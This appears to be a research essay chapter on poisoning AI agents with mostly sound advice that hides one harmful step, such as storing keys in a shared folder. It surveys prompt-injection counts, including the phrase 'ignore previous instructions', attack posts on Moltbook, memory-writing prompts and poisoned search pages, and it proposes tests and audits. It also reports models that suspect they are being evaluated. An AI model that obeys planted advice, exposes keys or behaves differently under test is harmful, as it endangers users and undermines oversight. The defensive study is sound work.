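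*The Facade of Truth* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of what a fixed test can miss about a model's vulnerability to false information. GPT-5 had to judge whether claims were misinformation, and on the hardest of three levels it was right 95.3% of the time without any fabricated evidence. With a baseline form of fabricated evidence, its accuracy rose to 99.0%, so anyone who tested only the baseline would have concluded that such evidence was no threat to GPT-5. But when the evidence was refined over several rounds, accuracy fell to 38.8% with the first round's evidence and 24.6% with the fifth's.

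Most of that fall came in the first round, and accuracy hardly changed after the third, so the attacker had probably found most of what this method could find. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a newer model might do better, but a test with the baseline evidence couldn't show whether it does.

An attacker can also do this work in private, because the models behind most agents are available to anyone. He can rewrite the post on his own computer until a copy of the agent follows it, much as the automated editor in Caville and colleagues' experiments rewrote saved web pages. Only the final version appears on the forum, so nobody there can learn from the failed attempts. Schlichtkrull expects content written to fool agents to become more common as more people use agents, partly because attackers may have fewer moral qualms about deceiving a machine.

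### One line must pass, but it must still do harm

The attacker has an advantage because he needs only one version to get through, while a forum has to judge every post. If each of 20 rewrites independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 88% of the time. He can also choose where to post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that research agents keep returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia when they answer questions on a common topic, so an attacker who adds a short text to one of those pages can reach many users. When the researchers planted text throughout a Reddit forum, agents cited it in 30% to 53% of cases, even though it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what they retrieved.

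Defenders have an advantage because the harmful line must achieve something for the attacker. He can change the vocabulary, the tone and the nine sound recommendations, but the line must still let a stranger read the keys, because without that effect the advice would be sound.

Hiding the consequence can also leave the attacker with fewer victims. In a made-up example, a version that names a public folder gets past the reader 10% of the time and exposes the keys whenever an agent follows it. A version that recommends "the sync folder" gets past the reader 90% of the time, but only 1 user in 20 has shared that folder with anyone. If agents follow whatever gets past the reader, the first version exposes the keys of 10% of users and the second exposes those of 4.5%.

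That trade-off exists only when disguise weakens the harm, and often it won't. Bi and colleagues improved a false claim's presentation without changing the claim itself, so it became more credible without becoming less harmful. An attacker could do the same for the tenth recommendation by adding an invented survey of security teams that back up their keys in the shared folder.

An attacker therefore has much less room to evade a check on what advice would do than a check on how it looks. This is a reason to ask who could read a key after each step, and a stronger reason to limit where keys may go. Neither defence is complete, because an attacker who knows the check will look for a harm it doesn't cover, such as a key saved in a folder that is private today but becomes public when the user next invites a colleague.

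### A test that could settle it

In the matched test of the post about keys, one version would state the harm openly and another would embed the same harm in sound advice. This would separate bad advice from planted commands. To show whether stronger models will catch the embedded harm, researchers would also have to run the test on several generations of models from the same developers. They should keep the posts private, since a later model that had seen them in training might recognise them without having better judgment.

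Chen and colleagues took precautions worth copying when they prepared their planted web pages. They kept the background facts verifiable and made only the central claim false. Human reviewers then removed stylistic signs that the pages were machine-written and replaced any invented product name that belonged to a real product.

Researchers need to test models on clean posts as well as altered ones to learn whether a newer model is better at telling them apart or just flags more posts. If an old model catches 70% of the altered posts and flags 5% of the clean ones, while a new model catches 90% but flags 20%, the new model may just be flagging more of everything. Researchers could have each model give a risk score instead of a yes or no, set each model's threshold so that it flags 5% of clean posts, and then compare the catch rates.

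The attacker should know which model the agent uses, what the reviewer looks for and which filters are used. Researchers would allow him a fixed number of rewrites and discard any that no longer put a dummy key where a stranger could read it. They would then try his best versions in new sessions and report success after 1, 10 and 100 rewrites. Running the attack with and without limits on the agent's actions would test the third view by showing how much those limits help.

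Newer models may make the results harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that suspects a folder of dummy keys is a test might be more careful than it would be with real ones, so the test setup has to look like an ordinary user's computer.

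If the embedded versions fail more often with each generation, and still fail after 100 rewrites, the first view would hold for harms of this kind. If only the open versions fail more often, progress against injection does little to stop Trojan knowledge. Newer models might also catch the original posts but miss the rewritten ones. Each new model would then protect its users only until attackers had practised on it, and owners would still need to limit where their keys can go.

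## How common it is outside the laboratory

How much effort to put into a defence depends partly on how often agents meet Trojan knowledge. If 1 post in 1,000 is bad, most of a detector's flags will be false alarms, and if it is 1 in a million, even a quick check on every post may not be worth the effort. Researchers have counted several kinds of attack on the open web, on Moltbook and in links sent by email, but none of them set out to count Trojan knowledge. It may still be rare, or researchers may be missing it because their detectors look for open attacks.

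### Commands planted in web pages

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one month's Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted commands, such as "ignore previous instructions", and they then reviewed the matches, partly by hand. More than half of the matches in the crawl were harmless, for example because the page was a tutorial about prompt injection.

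The researchers confirmed planted commands on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion crawled pages, or about 8 in every million. The paper's total of 11,722 pages also includes results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, so it isn't a share of the crawled pages.

Few of these commands were meant to steal from an agent's owner. The most common was an order to ignore the model's instructions and return random numbers. Website operators had written about 80% of the commands in the crawl. Across all the sources, many commands were meant to corrupt the output of programs that copy web pages or to forbid reuse of the content, and only 13 out of 15,387 were meant to extract secrets. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. Comments and other contributions from ordinary users, the closest match to a forum post, accounted for 220 commands on 127 pages of the crawl.

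The commands rarely worked, at least when the task was simply to summarise a page that contained them. The 13 models tested obeyed in 3.9% of runs with plain text and in about 1% or less with formats that preserved more of the page's structure. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained a command at that time. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

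This count would not have included the post about keys, which contains none of the phrases. Khodayari and colleagues say that their figure is a lower bound on explicit commands and that their method may miss implicit ones. Their figure therefore doesn't estimate how common bad advice is.

### Attack posts on Moltbook

Attacks seem to be far more common on Moltbook, the forum for agents. Two studies have counted them, but their data come from overlapping periods in January and February 2026, so they don't independently confirm each other.

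Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, ran a pattern-matching detector on 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days. It found 15,915 attacks, equal to about 3% of all posts and comments. Most of the paper's examples are fairly open. One post urged agents to break free from "human chains" and question their safety rules, and another hid a command in its code to see which agents would reply with the word "pineapple". The detector may have counted some posts that weren't attacks. One example describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code to exploit it, so it is a bug report as well as an attack.

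Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts, and received about twice as many comments. A few posts raised the attack average so much that it is weak evidence that agents vote harmful content to the top. The four highest-scoring posts, all of which *Agents in the Wild* lists as social engineering, had a combined score of about 2.77 million. Even if all 15,915 attacks were separate posts, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score, and the rest would average at most about 136. The paper gives no median. The scores also may not reflect real votes, since the code in the bug report could send 50 votes at once.

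*When Agents Talk* covers 228,684 posts from 17 days. The researchers had a language model label each post as benign or not, and then sort the rest into three groups:

| Label | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| **Manipulative** | 29,449 | 12.9% |
| **Malicious** | 3,378 | 1.5% |
| **Harmful, no group assigned** | 513 | 0.2% |

Together these make up 18.3% of posts, but most are hostile or manipulative rather than technically dangerous. The researchers warn that the manipulative group may be too broad. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the malicious posts, so their 1.5% share is more useful here.

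The number of attack posts is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because a few people can produce many posts. Two spam campaigns, probably run by one person, added 7,179 posts in a single day, including about 5,000 in one minute.

Two of the malicious posts in *When Agents Talk* come close to Trojan knowledge, but in both the harmful step is the point of the post rather than one bad change in a set of sound recommendations. One was a three-minute guide to registering as a citizen of "MoltGov". Its installation step loaded malware that stole keys and added the machine to a botnet, a network of computers under an attacker's control. The other offered agents free access to a Claude model, with settings that would send their traffic through a stranger's server. As with the backup folder, the harm depends on where the data goes.

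### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft found a different kind of hidden influence, all of it from ordinary businesses. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They identified 50 distinct prompts that tried to place a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products.

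Most of the attempts used a "Summarize with AI" button. When a user clicks it, her assistant opens with a prompt the company wrote. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, which is what the user wanted, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The makers of free software for adding these buttons advertise it as a way to make AI assistants more likely to cite a website.

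The mixture of a useful service and one self-serving line is similar to Trojan knowledge. But the line is a command, and Microsoft has published searches that look for such links using words like "remember" and "trusted". The count also covers attempts, not how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the recommendation. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

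### Rare, or missing from the counts?

None of these studies reports a confirmed case in which someone altered mostly sound technical advice to harm the agents that followed it. Their methods would probably have missed one:

| Count | How the researchers found items | Would it include the post about keys? |
|---|---|---|
| **Web crawl** | Known attack phrases, then review | No, because it contains none of the phrases |
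| ***Agents in the Wild*** | Patterns typical of attacks | Unlikely, unless its wording happened to match |
| ***When Agents Talk*** | A language model, then expert review of malicious posts | Unlikely, because the malicious label covers only explicit exploitation |
| **Microsoft** | Links that open an assistant with a prompt | No, because the post isn't such a link |

There are still reasons to think Trojan knowledge is rare. Hiding one harmful recommendation among nine good ones takes more skill than posting a harmful command, and attackers have little reason to do it while simple attacks still work. The people in these studies mostly used simple attacks. If many agents had lost keys by following bad advice, some owners would probably have traced the loss and published what they found, although an owner who finds the instruction in her agent's own notes may not look for where it came from.

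There is also direct evidence that people are planting false content that contains no commands. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes a China Central Television investigation, broadcast in March 2026, into firms that posted fake reviews online and could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of major Chinese AI assistants within hours. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report that moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements have said people are already attempting such manipulation. These cases came from journalists and moderators, and probably none of the four counts would have included them.

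Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also tested whether unusual wording would reveal planted promotions. They compared 300 altered extracts from user-written pages with 300 genuine ones, using three standard measures of how predictable a text is. The altered extracts were slightly more predictable on all three, so a filter that removed unusually worded text would tend to discard real users' posts and keep the planted ones.

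The evidence is fairly strong that open commands are rare on the web as a whole and much more common on Moltbook, but it doesn't support any rate for Trojan knowledge. The gap in the counts could contain thousands of altered posts or almost none. The cases of fake promotion show only that some people have a motive to write for AI readers.

### How far one page can travel

Even a rare page can reach many agents, because different queries on the same topic can lead them to the same page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran 176 queries on 11 topics, such as how to cancel an internet contract, through three open-source research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post. A single user-written page came up in as many as 48% of the queries on a topic.

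If only 1 post in 100,000 is bad, but that post is on a page that comes up in 48% of queries, agents will see it 48,000 times as often as they would if they picked posts at random. This is an extreme case, since most bad posts won't be on the most popular page. But an attacker can find that page by running the same searches beforehand.

In their main test, the researchers added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search-result extract for the page that each agent had retrieved most often on a topic:

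| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invention, out of all reports | Reports naming the invention, out of those that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Co-STORM** | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| **STORM** | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| **OmniThink** | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The widely reported range of 38–51% is in the last column. Across all reports, the range is 22–37%. The retrieval rates here also exceed the 48% the paper gives as a maximum for a single page, so these figures are only a rough guide to a popular page's reach.

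How often agents retrieve user-written pages depends heavily on the topic. These pages came up repeatedly for questions about cancelling services and choosing dating apps, but hardly ever for questions about weight-loss supplements, where official health sites may displace them. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM retrieved the planted text 21.5% of the time and named the invented compound in 10% of its reports. Use of user-written pages also varies by agent. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from them, while OpenAI's equivalent took 0.4%. The researchers didn't attack either product, because that would have meant putting false content on the live web.

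They also assumed that the planted text would stay online long enough for a search engine to find it. A site's moderators might remove it first, and the study did not measure how often moderators catch this kind of text. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* includes a reply from Reddit, which says it has fought coordinated manipulation for two decades and now asks suspicious accounts that appear automated to verify that a human runs them.

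Luo and Chen examined what happens after a page reaches the model. Their main method resembles Trojan knowledge because they took real web pages about 225 products and changed only the main brand name to an invented one. Each model read ten search results and made a recommendation. When only the first result was altered, six open-weights models, whose files anyone can download, recommended the invented brand in 2–27% of cases. When the altered page was ranked second to tenth instead, the rate was 1–4%. When the top three results were altered, the rate ranged from 13% to 74% across 12 models.

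An attacker therefore needs the top position, or several pages near it. This may be easier than it sounds, since at least 52% of the first-place results in the study came from sites where users can post, compared with about 23% of all results. Luo and Chen also found that altered pages misled models less often when the models had knowledge of the real brands. With the top three pages altered, the average rate was 23% for phones and computers and 82% for restaurants. Advice on how an agent should store its keys is fairly new, so models may have less knowledge of it, although neither study tested this.

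Both studies measure whether a model's answer includes an invented product. Copying keys to a shared folder is more serious, and an agent may be more careful about doing that than about recommending a restaurant. The retrieval figures apply better to such cases, because a search engine ranks a page before the agent decides what to do with the page's advice.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Microsoft could tell who was behind the prompts it found because each one named the company it was meant to help, as promotional attacks usually do. The post about keys doesn't need to name anyone, and a careless person could have written the same thing.

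Evidence from outside the post can help show whether the bad advice was deliberate. An honest mistake is less likely if the author controls the folder or posts the same recommendation from six accounts. Changing "private folder" to "shared folder" after the post has become popular would also look suspicious, though he might have been correcting what he thought was an error. Even a theft doesn't prove intent, because a thief who searches public folders for keys could find a backup that someone put there after following honest but bad advice.

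*When Agents Talk* labels content by how risky it is, not by what its author intended. Its count therefore includes honest mistakes, but a count limited to proven attacks would miss every attacker who hid the evidence. Honest mistakes could easily outnumber attacks. In the study by Redmiles and colleagues, professionals did not rate about a tenth of ordinary security recommendations as effective, and nobody had reason to think that attackers had written them.

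### An audit of what agents read

Experts could settle much of this by checking a random sample of the advice that agents have retrieved. Companies that run agents probably have records of it, though they would need to remove private information from users' requests. The sample should come from retrievals rather than a list of web pages, so that a page read 1,000 times is 1,000 times as likely to be selected. It would then show how often agents retrieve bad advice. Counting each page once would instead show how common pages with bad advice are.

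The experts would have to check every recommendation, including those in posts that no detector had flagged. They would record whether each one was sound, harmful to anyone who followed it, or harmful only with certain settings. They would look for evidence of intent afterwards, so that an author's good reputation didn't affect their judgment of the advice.

Experts miss harmful changes too. To estimate how many, the organisers could add some posts they had altered themselves, without telling the experts which ones. If the experts caught 60% of those and found six harmful changes in the real sample, the true number would be around ten, assuming the real changes were about as hard to spot.

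The audit would have to be large if harmful changes are rare. If the experts found none in 3,000 randomly chosen retrievals, and missed nothing, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. If each post had ten recommendations and each recommendation took two minutes to check, one expert would need about 1,000 hours. Agents often retrieve the same pages, so the experts could reuse some of their work, but having a second expert check each post would double the hours. A smaller audit could begin with advice about passwords, keys and software installation, where one bad line can do the most damage.
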